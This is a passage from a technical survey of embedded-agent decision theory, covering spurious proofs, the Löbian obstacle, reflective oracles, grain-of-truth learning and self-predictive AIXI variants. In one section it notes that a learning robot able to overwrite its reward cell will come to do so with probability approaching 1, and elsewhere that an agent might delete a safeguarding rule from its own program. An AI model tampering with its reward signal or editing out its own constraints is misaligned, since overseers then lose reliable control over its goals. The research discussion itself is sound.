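They concede that the design is slightly unfair, since it treats the 5 as the action to take on finding a proof and the 10 as the default. An agent that looks for any proof about the payoffs, shortest first, takes the 10 in this simple world, because the straightforward proofs are very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer when the world's program is harder to analyse, while the straightforward proofs do. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, identifies two steps in the derivation for such an agent that work only if the agent knows enough about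 the order in which it will find proofs.

### Repairs to the proof-based agent

One fix prevents the agent from proving which bill it will not take. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev 2011) gives the agent an oracle that reports whether a statement is provable. (UDT, or updateless decision theory, evaluates a policy by what follows from the agent's program having that policy.) The agent first checks, for each action, whether its proof system can prove that it will not take that action. If there is such a proof, it takes the action immediately. Otherwise, it finds a provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest one.

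In the two-bill example, suppose the system proved "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0". From the world's program, it can also prove "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 10". Together these imply that the agent does not take the 10. Once the system proves that, the agent immediately takes the 10, so the system has proved something false. If the system proves only true statements, it therefore can't prove the first statement. The agent never encounters that spurious statement, and it takes the 10.

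This agent acts optimally but can't predict its own choice. Its proof system can't prove that the agent takes the 10, because it would then also prove that the agent does not take the 5, and the agent would respond by taking the 5. An observer who assumes that the system proves only true statements can predict the choice.

Benson-Tilsen calls the rule "playing chicken with the universe". He considers agents that have a halting oracle and go through the possible payoffs of each action in a known order. He proves that such an agent is guaranteed to take the best action if and only if its search starts, for every action, with a payoff at least as high as any the agent could receive. This order has the same effect as Slepnev's check, because if the agent could prove that it would not take the 10, it could also prove that taking the 10 pays a million dollars, and it would then take the 10.

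Benson-Tilsen is not satisfied with this solution because the agent sabotages its knowledge of itself and might delete the rule if it could edit its own program. It's also unclear how to extend the rule to agents that reason with probabilities.

The rule can work without an oracle if the agent knows that the straightforward proofs have at most L symbols. Combining a spurious proof of that length with a straightforward one would give a proof, slightly longer than 2L, that the agent will not take a certain action. Vladimir_Nesov therefore has the agent check all proofs up to this greater length and contradict any prediction of its own action that it finds. A commenter on his post objected that changing the length of the check also changes the agent's program, which could change L. Vladimir_Nesov agreed that this was possible.

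Another suggestion is that a real agent is never certain of its own action, because its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant reply with the example of an agent that nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects the right path to be terrible, because an agent with damaged circuits would do badly there. Conditioning on the right path no longer means dividing by zero, but the comparison between the paths is still useless. Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally gives it real evidence, but only about what happens when it acts unpredictably. For example, it may go unpunished for a theft that nobody could have foreseen, but an employer who can read its program would never hire it if its policy were to steal.

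Another reply is to stop using the material conditional, the logician's "if", for this purpose. A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* blames the whole problem on using it in place of the counterfactual "if" in "what would happen if". But it is hard to say what the counterfactual "if" means when the agent's program is fixed, since any output other than the actual one is then logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that decision theory for embedded agents needs an account of such impossible suppositions.

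Benson-Tilsen mentions a simpler method, which is to consider what payoff a different program would receive if it took the 10. When the payoff depends only on the action, this gives the correct values and no spurious proofs. He does not adopt it because he wants to study agents that can recognise copies of themselves in the world by deduction, which requires reasoning about their own program.

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

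An agent that can rewrite its program also has to judge the decisions of its future versions. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study a cautious design with a safe default action. An untrusted component may suggest another action, but it must supply a proof that the action's expected value is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. Anyone who believes that the proof system proves only truths can see that this agent does at least as well as the default.

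Now suppose the suggestion is to install a new version of the agent with the same design. The agent can't check the new version's future proofs one by one, because they don't exist yet, so it must prove in general that whatever the new version proves is true. If both versions use the same proof system, that system would have to prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for every statement S. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove every statement and so be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove the general principle, and the agent can't use this argument to approve even an obviously harmless new version, a limitation known as the Löbian obstacle.

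Simply adding the principle has bad effects that are visible without formal logic. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed but does not care when. At each step, it can press the button or leave everything unchanged until the next step. It reasons that its next version will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed anyway, so it can safely wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them presses it. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent with a standard proof system can't complete this reasoning, so it presses the button.

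One partial solution is for each version of the agent to use a slightly weaker proof system than the version before, which the stronger system can endorse. An agent that starts seven levels up can rewrite itself at most seven times. A better construction allows an endless series of rewrites, but works only for statements of a certain form, such as "at every time t, this checkable condition holds up to t". This covers conditions like "the agent has not destroyed the world", and comparisons of discounted reward when a program can compute the rewards and weights.

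The obstacle affects agents that require a proof, and a robot could instead test the new version for a week. Fallenstein and Soares admit that reasoning about the world by formal proof is unrealistic, but they expect similar problems elsewhere and cite a probabilistic system that runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same problem in standard logics of knowledge and belief. These assume that an agent knows whatever the logic proves, knows the consequences of what it knows, and, when it knows something, knows that it knows it. If the logic also allows self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem follows, and the logic becomes inconsistent if we further assume that whatever an agent knows is true. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid this.

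### Evaluating the decision from outside

Despite these difficulties, an outsider can still work out which bill the agent ought to take. Commenters in the forum thread *Simulation argument meets decision theory* disagreed about what this means for the halting problem. The thread concerns a player who can press "sim" or "not sim" and does not know whether she is the original or a copy. If the original presses "sim", she gets $10 and a computer runs 1000 copies of her, who face what looks like the same choice and get $2 for "sim" or $1 for "not sim". If the original presses "not sim", she gets $9 and the computer runs no copies.

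One commenter suspected that this was really the halting problem, because the simulated players are also trying to work out what the computer will do. Another answered that the player can consider each option in turn without simulating anyone. If she presses "sim", there are 1001 players, of whom one gets $10 and the rest get $2, for an average of about $2.01. If she presses "not sim", she must be the original and gets $9. The participants disputed whether this is the right comparison, since "sim" pays each player a dollar more, whether original or simulated, but either calculation takes only a few lines.

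A later comment in the thread distinguishes the question of which action is best from the question of which computations the player should perform to find it. The first is asked from outside the problem and does not involve self-simulation. The second is the embedded question, and the commenter answers that simulating oneself is a poor choice of computation because it will not finish. Taking the outside view removes this regress, though it does not make every problem computable, as the lever game shows.

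Demski and Garrabrant reply that the outside view assumes much of what an embedded agent has to work out. Asking how different agents would fare requires having already separated the agent from the rest of the world, leaving a place where each agent could go. The cleaning robot may have to discover that its supervisor keeps a copy of its program, and that changing its policy would change what the copy does. Once it has a description of the world that marks every such copy, it can compare policies just as an outsider would.

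### What the proofs rule out

The diagonal proofs show that no forecaster can predict every program's exact action early enough for that program to use the prediction. Dropping one of these requirements can make forecasting possible, depending on which one.

Lloyd's argument also covers deciders that toss coins or use quantum mechanics, because a forecaster of exact actions still fails on some of them. Forecasting probabilities instead of exact actions helps more, and *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses this approach to avoid the diagonal argument.

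A forecaster that may answer "unknown" can avoid ever being wrong. It can run a program for a million steps, report the action if the program has acted by then, and otherwise output "unknown". When the robot's program C runs this forecaster on C's own code, the simulation reaches the limit before C has acted, so the forecaster outputs "unknown". C needs a further rule for choosing an action in that case, but no action it chooses makes the forecaster wrong.

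A forecaster can also be exact if it only has to predict a limited class of agents. Lloyd's example is a thermostat, which has two internal states and is completely predictable to any more capable machine. A designer can also build an agent whose action does not depend on forecasts of that action.

If the forecast can be late, the forecaster can run the agent until its deadline and see what it does. Lateness here is measured in computing steps, not seconds. Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates a brain faster than the brain works, so the prediction comes before the decision even though the computer has done no less work.

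An agent can also find a good policy without predicting its own choice. To decide whether to overwrite its reward cell, the cleaning robot needs to know what the cell would contain under each policy, but not which policy it will choose.

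## Reflective oracles and consistent self-prediction

The control program C does the opposite of what a forecaster predicts, so any forecaster that must name a single action in advance will be wrong about C, but one that gives probabilities need not be. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single device, which they call a reflective oracle, could give consistent probabilistic forecasts for all programs at once, including programs that consult it before they act. No computer can fully reproduce such an oracle, but we can use it to ask what embedded agents could achieve if they could predict themselves and one another.

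### Questions about probabilities

A question to the oracle consists of a program T, an input x and a fraction p. It asks whether T, run on x, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. T may toss coins, and it may put questions of its own to the same oracle. If T always finishes with an output of 0 or 1, the rules are:

1. If the probability is greater than p, the oracle returns "yes".
2. If the probability is less than p, the oracle returns "no".
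3. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer, and it may pick one at random with any odds.

Each call uses fresh randomness, so under the third rule the same question can bring different answers.

Let an output of 1 mean "sweep" and 0 mean "dock". C obtains its own text and asks the oracle whether it will sweep with a probability greater than 1/2. It docks if the answer is "yes" and sweeps if the answer is "no". Let a be the probability of a "yes", so that C sweeps with probability 1 − a. If 1 − a were greater than 1/2, the first rule would make a equal to 1, and C would never sweep. If 1 − a were less than 1/2, the second rule would make a equal to 0, and C would always sweep. Both cases are contradictory, so a must be 1/2. C then sweeps half the time, and the third rule allows the oracle to answer with a fair coin. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal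 Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that every reflective oracle must answer this question with even odds. Other questions can require different odds. If C asks about 0.7 instead of 1/2, it sweeps with probability 0.7, and the oracle returns "yes" 30% of the time.

C can also ask about other fractions. The oracle will return "yes" for 0.4 and "no" for 0.6, and with enough questions C can narrow down its own probability of sweeping to any precision. But no finite number of questions establishes that the probability is exactly 1/2. A version of C that asks the same question 1001 times and does the opposite of the majority answer also sweeps half the time.

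The forecast meets every requirement of the diagonal argument except that of naming a single action.

### Programs that never finish

Suppose a program sweeps with probability 0.5, docks with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must then return "yes" for every p below 0.5 and "no" for every p above 0.8. For values in between, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein accept any answer. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, with one cutoff q between 0.5 and 0.8. The oracle returns "yes" below q and "no" above it. This divides the remaining 0.3 between the two outputs, so that sweeping gets probability q and docking gets 1 − q.

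A program can find q by repeated halving. It queries the oracle about 1/2, then about 3/4 if the answer was "yes" or 1/4 if it was "no", and so on. Ten queries narrow q to an interval of length 1/1024. The search never runs the program being predicted, so it works even if that program is stuck in an endless simulation of itself. Computer scientists call the resulting probabilities the completion of the program. They always add to 1, so every program now defines a proper policy or environment.

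We cannot tell from the completion whether a program halts, because a cutoff of 0.6 may belong to a program that sweeps with probability 0.6 or to one that never outputs anything. Leike and colleagues prove that no single program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. Consistent self-prediction therefore requires less than a solution to the halting problem.

A specially chosen oracle could still contain a solution to the halting problem. The rules place no limits on the cutoffs for a program that loops forever on every input, so an oracle could set that program's cutoff for input x to 1 if program number x halts and to 0 if it doesn't. Wyeth and colleagues show that for any choice of cutoffs for such a program, some reflective oracle has those cutoffs.

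### Why consistent answers exist

For C alone, finding a consistent answer took a few lines. A reflective oracle has to be consistent about infinitely many programs, which may query the oracle about one another in circles. Fallenstein and colleagues prove this is possible by describing the oracle with two tables. The answer table lists the probability of a "yes" to each question. The program table lists the probability that each program, at each point in its computation, will go on to output 1.

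Each table constrains the other. A program's entry is 1 if it has just output 1 and 0 if it has just output 0. If its next step is an ordinary calculation, its entry equals the entry for the state it reaches. If it tosses a coin, its entry is the average of the entries for the two possible next states. If it consults the oracle, the average is weighted by the probabilities in the answer table. Under the three rules, a question's entry in the answer table is 1 if the program's probability is above p, 0 if it is below p, and anything from 0 to 1 if it is exactly p. A program in an endless loop only has to have the same entry at every step, so the oracle may complete it in any way.

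For any pair of tables, these constraints define a set of permitted revisions. A reflective oracle is a pair that is a permitted revision of itself. Ky Fan's infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists under three conditions. Every pair must have at least one permitted revision, and any average of two permitted revisions of a pair must also be permitted. Finally, if a sequence of pairs and a sequence of their permitted revisions both converge, the limit of the revisions must be a permitted revision of the limit of the pairs.

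The third rule secures the last condition. For C, the program table sets the probability of sweeping to 1 − a, which is a falling straight line when plotted against a. In the answer table, a jumps from 0 to 1 as the probability of sweeping passes 1/2. Because the answer table allows any value of a at exactly 1/2, a segment connects the two sides of the jump, and the line crosses it at a = 1/2. Without that segment, the line would pass through the gap and no answer would be consistent.

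For a finite list of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues also give a more elementary proof using game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own. Suppose the programs on the list ask only questions that are also on the list, and each asks at most a fixed number of them. For each question, one player picks "yes" or "no". Picking "no" gives a payoff of p, and picking "yes" gives a payoff equal to the probability that the program outputs 1. In C's case, the payoffs are 1/2 for "no" and 1 − a for "yes", so equilibrium requires a to be 1/2. This case also needs two extra players, who copy the first player's odds so that the payoff can depend on them. An algorithm for finding Nash equilibria then finds consistent answers for the whole list.

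### Approaching the oracle by computation

The general proof uses the axiom of choice and gives no method for finding the answers. Leike and colleagues found a method that converges to them. Their program numbers all possible questions. At stage k, it assigns each of the first k questions a provisional probability of "yes", rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It checks these probabilities by running the program in each question for k steps and adding up the probabilities of the resulting outputs. It leaves out runs that need more than k steps or depend on questions after the first k, and it allows for rounding. For example, if the probability of a 1 already exceeds the question's threshold p, the probability of "yes" must be 1.

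If the odds pass the check, the program moves on to stage k + 1, where it adds a question and may adjust the earlier odds by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. If no permitted adjustment passes, it goes back to an earlier stage and tries different odds. The existence proof shows that there is a reflective oracle, and rounding its odds at every stage gives an endless series of tables that pass. Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, so the program can return to it only finitely often. Eventually it settles on an endless series, whose limit is a reflective oracle.

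At least one reflective oracle is therefore limit-computable, and so is everything a program can compute with it. As with any limit computation, nobody can tell how close the current answers are to the final ones.

No program can supply an error bound for every question. Suppose a program could calculate any reflective oracle's odds to within 1/3. The robot could then calculate the odds for its own question instead of asking the oracle, and take the less likely action without tossing a coin. Because the robot would now act deterministically, the true odds would have to be 0 or 1, and an estimate within 1/3 would be enough to tell which. The robot would then do the opposite of a correct forecast, which is a contradiction. A reflective oracle can exist alongside programs like C only because they cannot calculate its answers.

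### Optimal policies that use the oracle

In a known, computable environment, an ordinary program can find an ε-optimal policy, but exact ties can prevent it from finding an optimal one. Leike and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle removes this obstacle. For every environment that a program can compute with the oracle, some optimal policy is computable with the same oracle. The environment may contain other agents that use the oracle, including ones as capable as the agent itself.

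The agent first estimates the probabilities of its next observations by repeated halving. It can then use these to approximate each action's value to any tolerance by ignoring distant rewards, as before, but if two actions have equal value, it might keep refining its estimates forever.

To avoid this, the agent constructs a program E that outputs 1 with probability

(V(first action) − V(second action) + 1) / 2

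and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. For the two-step robot, emptying the bag first had a value of 0.398 and sweeping first had a value of 0.358, so E outputs 1 with probability 0.52. The oracle returns "yes" and the robot empties the bag. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may return either answer, but then both actions are optimal. The agent never has to know that there was a tie. With more than two actions, it compares the first two, then the better of them with the third, and so on.

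E can have the right probability even though the agent knows the values only approximately. The agent generates a random number digit by digit while refining its estimate of the probability, until the number is clearly above or below the estimate. With probability 1, this happens after finitely many digits.

The resulting policy may be randomised. Every environment of this kind has a deterministic optimal policy, but Leike and colleagues note that such policies are typically not computable with the oracle. For instance, computing a policy that always sweeps in a tie would require detecting ties, and the oracle's answers do not distinguish a tie from a very small difference.

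For example, Wyeth and colleagues describe an opponent that uses a numbered list of all programs that can use the oracle. At step t, the opponent asks the oracle which action program t is more likely to take in the current situation, and takes the other one. If the robot earns a point whenever its action matches the opponent's, no deterministic policy computable with the oracle is optimal. Any such policy is some program on the list, say number 50, so at step 50 the robot is certain to earn nothing, although the other action would have earned a point. An optimal policy computable with the oracle has to toss a fair coin at the step that matches its own number.

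### Beliefs that include equally capable agents

So far the agent has known its environment, including the programs of any other agents in it. Usually it would have to learn about them. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, observe one another's moves and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They assumed that each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition they called a grain of truth. They proved that these players learn to predict one another and eventually play almost as in an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which each player's payoff is within ε of the best available against the others.

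This condition is hard to meet. If all players choose best responses to their beliefs, those best responses must be among the strategies the players consider possible. One simple set of strategies meets the condition in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in a round by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The set contains "cooperate until step t, or until the other player defects, then defect forever" for every t, together with the version that never defects first. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, one of them is a best response. If we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, this is no longer true. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains best responses to beliefs about itself.

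More computing power alone does not let an agent optimally predict environments as powerful as itself. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains why for pure prediction. The best predictor for sequences that ordinary programs generate requires a stronger machine, such as one with a halting oracle. But these stronger machines can also generate sequences, and the best predictor for those requires a still stronger machine. AIXI has the same problem, since it is more powerful than any of the environments it considers.

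With a reflective oracle, the predictor can belong to the class it predicts. Wyeth and colleagues take the class of all policies computable with a given reflective oracle, which includes all ordinary computable policies, and construct a mixture of them that is itself in the class. The weighted mixture is not quite a policy at first, because its weights, like AIXI's, add up to less than 1 and a program can approximate them only from below. They complete it with a program that reads its own source code and queries the oracle for its own completed probabilities, which it uses for the division in Bayes' rule. Because the program queries the oracle instead of simulating itself, it avoids an endless loop. The completed program gives every sequence of actions at least the probability that the weighted mixture gives it, which is enough for learning.

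A best response to this mixture is also in the class, by the theorem on optimal policies. Each player can therefore consider every strategy in the class possible, choose a best response, and still play a strategy the others consider possible.

Kusum shows that this also helps a predictor learn about one part of a world whose other parts it can't predict. Suppose every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, and the remaining bits follow no computable rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that Solomonoff induction, the predictive part of AIXI, can fail to learn even this. In their example, the unrestricted bits depend on the predictor's own forecasts. With a reflective oracle, one of the hypotheses is a modified copy of the predictor, which keeps the predictor's forecasts for the unrestricted bits and forecasts a repeat for the others. The predictor's total score can fall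 only a limited amount behind that of any hypothesis in its class. Since the two differ only on the repeated bits, the predictor must learn to forecast those correctly. The expected sum of its squared errors is at most about 0.35 × (K + c), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the rule and c is a constant that does not depend on the rule. (A normalised version of ordinary Solomonoff induction also learns this pattern.)

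### Learning to play against equals

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they don't. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if Bayesian players know the game and hold the mixture beliefs described above, their play approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. If they care almost only about the current round, each comes close to showing heads half the time. The oracle's answers break the tie at random when heads and tails have equal value, so the players randomize without preferring randomness as such.

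Earlier impossibility theorems seemed to rule this out. John Nachbar proved that, for a broad range of games, four properties of a class of strategies are incompatible:

- The players learn to predict one another.
- The class remains closed under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- Each player has a nearly best response in the class.
- For every random strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the random one gives more than some fixed probability.

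The reflective class lacks the last property. The class includes the opponent that contradicts program number t at step t. Every deterministic policy in the class takes, at some step, an action that this opponent never takes at that step.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that equilibrium fails if the payoffs vary by tiny random amounts. The values of heads and tails are then almost never exactly equal, so rational players don't randomise, and a player who could predict a deterministic opponent would exploit that opponent. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the class contains only countably many environments, while a random real number is almost certainly not computable by any program. The oracle also has some freedom in how it completes programs that never halt, which can shift the players' beliefs until the two values are exactly equal. Their result therefore covers only payoffs that a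 program can compute, with or without access to the oracle.

If the players don't know the game, Bayesian learning can fail even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues describe two such players in a game of matching pennies. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. The first wins two rounds in three, although each could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But each began with a strong belief that departing from its own pattern would mean zero reward forever. Since both earn something by continuing, neither tests this belief.

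Thompson sampling avoids this failure. The agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs and follows an optimal policy for that environment for a while. It then updates its beliefs and picks again. From time to time it therefore acts on hypotheses it considers unlikely, and so discovers whether they are true. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players do this, the probability that each one's policy is within ε of a best response approaches 1, for every ε above zero and every computable game. The players need not know at the start that other players exist, and their policies are limit-computable. (Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom wrote the 2016 paper, say it did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem about purely Bayesian players, and they supply that solution.)

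The theorem evaluates each policy only from the player's current situation onwards. If a cleaning robot drives down the stairs while testing a hypothesis, and no policy can earn any reward afterwards, the robot counts as optimal from then on. There is also no bound on how long convergence takes, and players generally don't learn how the others would behave in situations that never arise.

Suppose a robot can always overwrite its reward cell, that doing so leaves its program intact, and that doing so is better by more than ε than any policy that leaves the cell alone. By the theorem, the probability that the robot's policy overwrites the cell then approaches 1.

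### Which oracle, and optimal against what

Suppose two robots meet in a corridor. If both keep left, each earns 1. If both keep right, where the floor is rough, each earns 0.1. If one keeps left and the other right, they collide and earn nothing. This game has three Nash equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or each keeps left with probability 1/11, which earns each robot about 0.09 on average. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle leads the players to it. Each robot asks the oracle whether left is better for it than right, and the oracle's answers are consistent in all three cases. With the wrong oracle, the robots may therefore earn a tenth or less of what they could have, even though each acts optimally given what the other does.

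The robots also need to share an oracle. If one consults an oracle in which both keep left and the other consults an oracle in which both keep right, they collide, even though each acts optimally according to its own oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for separate players. They consider it more reasonable for a single agent that models both itself and its environment, which is how *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses such oracles. They also speculate that members of a common culture might share something similar.

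Even with a single robot and a suitable oracle, a policy that is "optimal" in the theorem's sense can earn less than another program would. Suppose that before work starts, a supervisor asks the oracle whether the robot's program is more likely to dock than to sweep at the end of the day, and gives the robot 1 point if so. When the day ends, sweeping earns 0.2 and docking earns nothing. By then the robot has either received the point or not, so sweeping is better, and the policy in the theorem sweeps. The oracle forecasts this correctly, so the robot earns 0.2 in total, whereas a program that always docked would have earned 1. Fallenstein and colleagues state that their agents follow causal decision theory, which compares actions by their effects while holding everything else fixed, including forecasts already made. A robot that always docked would have faced a different forecast, and so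 a different environment from the one in which the theorem makes its comparison.

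## Idealised agents that predict their own actions

AIXI and the oracle agents of the previous section choose an action by working out a whole plan and assuming that they will carry it out. An agent that runs on physical hardware may fail to do so. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would never learn to avoid these rooms, because it plans its future actions instead of predicting them and would assume each time that it will behave properly inside.

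Several researchers have designed agents whose beliefs also cover their own actions. The designs differ in the form of those beliefs and in how far ahead the agent plans.

### The agent as part of the world's computation

In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a series of models called space-time embedded intelligence, in which the universe is a computation and the agent is to some degree part of it. In the most extreme model, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Such an agent has beliefs about its own actions, or a way of planning, only if its bits happen to encode them. Orseau and Ring define value and intelligence for these agents but don't give a rule for choosing actions.

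Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but because it assumes so little, they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. The other designs keep more of AIXI.

### Joint AIXI

AIXI predicts only its percepts, meaning its observations and rewards, and treats its actions as inputs. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* mentions the alternative of treating the actions as random too and conditioning on them. Wyeth and Hutter analyse such an agent, joint AIXI. Each of its hypotheses is a program that generates the whole sequence of actions and percepts. It still plans like AIXI, by searching through all its future actions for the best plan.

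AIXI and joint AIXI differ mainly in how they update their beliefs. AIXI shifts weight between hypotheses only when it receives a percept, whereas joint AIXI also updates on each of its own actions, giving more weight to the hypotheses that predicted that action. Suppose a robot gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Under the first, the floor is wet and the robot docks 90% of the time. Under the second, the floor is dry and it docks 10% of the time. If the robot uses joint AIXI, its probability that the floor is wet rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when it considers docking. With AIXI, the probability stays at 0.5. Joint AIXI therefore follows a form of evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what an agent should expect on learning that it had taken that action.

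Bayesian learning is reliable when one of the hypotheses generates the true history. Joint AIXI isn't guaranteed to have such a hypothesis, because its actions come from a maximisation that may be harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. Their test world has two actions, 0 and 1, and the reward always equals the action. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane used the same sequence against Solomonoff induction, with each unrestricted bit followed by a copy of itself. Here the unrestricted bits are the actions and the copies are the rewards.

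For some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the reward matching the action does not stay high, and the total probability it assigns to the actual rewards shrinks to zero. AIXI's mixture always assigns those rewards at least a fixed positive probability, because one of its hypotheses is that the reward copies the action.

The failure comes from hypotheses that may stop producing output. At some step the mixture might assign probability 0.6 to a matching reward, 0.001 to a mismatch and the remaining 0.399 to the sequence ending. Normalisation leaves out the last possibility and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, which raises the probability of a match to 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised mixture learns to predict every deterministic environment that a program can compute, even if an adversary chooses the actions. They think the result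 is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but this is an open problem.

Neither result shows how joint AIXI would behave. In the copying world, the best policy is to take action 1 forever. The history would then be an endless sequence of 1s, which a very short program generates, so joint AIXI would learn to predict it. The failure requires a sequence of actions that no program can generate, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one.

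### Self-AIXI and its one-step choice

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) separates the agent's beliefs about itself from its beliefs about the world. Its agent, Self-AIXI, has AIXI's mixture of environments and also a mixture of policies it might be following. Each action it takes shifts weight towards the policies that gave that action a higher probability.

For each available action, Self-AIXI estimates the total reward it would get if it took that action now and afterwards behaved as its self-model predicts. It then takes the action with the highest estimate instead of searching for a plan.

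The choice can therefore depend heavily on the self-model. Suppose the two-step cleaning robot expects to dock in step two if its bag is full or jammed. If the bag is empty, it expects to sweep with probability p and to dock otherwise. Sweeping first is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.68, as before. Emptying the bag first is worth

0.9 × (0.8 × (p + 0.2 × (1 − p)) + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.18 + 0.576p

The robot therefore empties the bag only if p is above about 0.87. But if it reached step two with an empty bag, it would certainly sweep, because sweeping would earn 1 and docking 0.2.

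The self-model can improve with experience. The agent chooses an action that, by its own estimates, is at least as good as the one its self-model predicted. The self-model then learns to predict this better behaviour, and the next choice can improve on it again. The game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero similarly train a network to predict the good moves that a search has found. Catt and colleagues compared computable approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five environments, and the Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

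The main theorem about Self-AIXI is that it converges to AIXI. On the histories Self-AIXI generates, the expected gap between its policy's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero, with both values calculated under the mixture of environments. The theorem makes two assumptions about the agent's self-model.

### Whether the agent's own policy is among its hypotheses

The proof assumes that Self-AIXI's policy is one of the policies in its mixture. Satisfying this assumption is a version of the grain of truth problem, because the policy depends on the mixture that must contain it. Catt and colleagues did not construct a class of policies that satisfies the assumption.

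Wyeth and colleagues later did so with the same oracle-based class and mixture they use for games. A program with the oracle can pick a highest-value action, so it can also carry out Self-AIXI's one-step choice. Self-AIXI's policy is therefore in the class too. The environments may use the same oracle.

Wyeth and colleagues also correct a formula in the original paper that leaves the self-model unchanged while the agent considers an action. In their version, the agent first updates its self-model as if it had taken the action. If every policy in the mixture that empties the bag in step one also sweeps in step two, this update raises p to 1 when the agent considers emptying the bag.

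### Sink or swim

The other assumption, which Catt and colleagues call being sensible off-policy, concerns actions the agent does not take. The agent's shortfall is the best possible value minus the value of the policy it predicts for itself. The assumption is that, on average, no action leads to a shortfall much larger than the one that follows the agent's actual choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shortfall after any other action must be less than 1.11 times as large. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this holds except in exotic cases.

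Wyeth objects that the condition essentially assumes the conclusion. He describes a simple case, suggested by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, in which the condition can fail. An agent on an island wants to get to another island. It is an excellent swimmer, so the optimal policy is to jump in and swim across. But once in the water it could choose to sink and drown, and the agent is not certain that it would swim.

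Suppose reaching the other island is worth twice as much as staying, and drowning is worth nothing. Self-AIXI then jumps only if its self-model gives swimming a probability above 1/2. Otherwise it stays and never sees itself swim, so its self-model may not improve. If it were in the water, it would swim, because swimming is the better action there.

An agent that planned ahead like AIXI would jump in and swim across, but it would also keep going back into the irradiated rooms. Wyeth concludes that agents seem to face inherent trade-offs between trusting their future actions and being able to learn that those actions may go wrong.

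### Self-reflective AIXI and corrupted actions

Wyeth proposes self-reflective AIXI, which combines joint AIXI's single set of beliefs about actions and percepts with Self-AIXI's one-step choice. It uses a reflective oracle, so its policy is as easy to compute as its hypotheses. Joint AIXI's adversarial failure therefore cannot arise if the environment is also computable with the oracle.

With an oracle, it makes little difference whether the agent has joint beliefs about its actions and its environment or separate beliefs about each. Wyeth shows that the joint mixture and the combination of two separate mixtures give every history the same probability up to a constant factor. An agent that starts with separate beliefs can approximately learn that its actions and its environment are connected, and one that starts with joint beliefs can learn that they are not.

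Because self-reflective AIXI predicts the actions it will actually take, it can learn about hardware faults. Suppose it controls a robot that earns a reward of 1 for working properly in an irradiated room, 0 for crashing into the equipment there, and 0.6 for waiting outside. If radiation makes the robot crash half the time, the agent can learn that entering is worth only 0.5, and it will keep the robot outside.

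This works when the fault determines the action completely, so the agent's choice makes no difference, or when the hardware has a small, equal chance of replacing the chosen action with a different one. Wyeth argues that in these situations self-reflective AIXI chooses the best action whenever its choice has an effect, provided the environment and the fault are both computable with the oracle and the agent has learned to predict them.

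It does less well if the fault swaps two actions. If the wiring swaps "left" and "right", for example, a robot trying to go left still selects "left" and goes right. An earlier design by Wyeth and Hutter, which Wyeth now calls hardened AIXI, can handle this. It recalculates at every step which actions it meant to take, so it can treat the swap as part of the environment.

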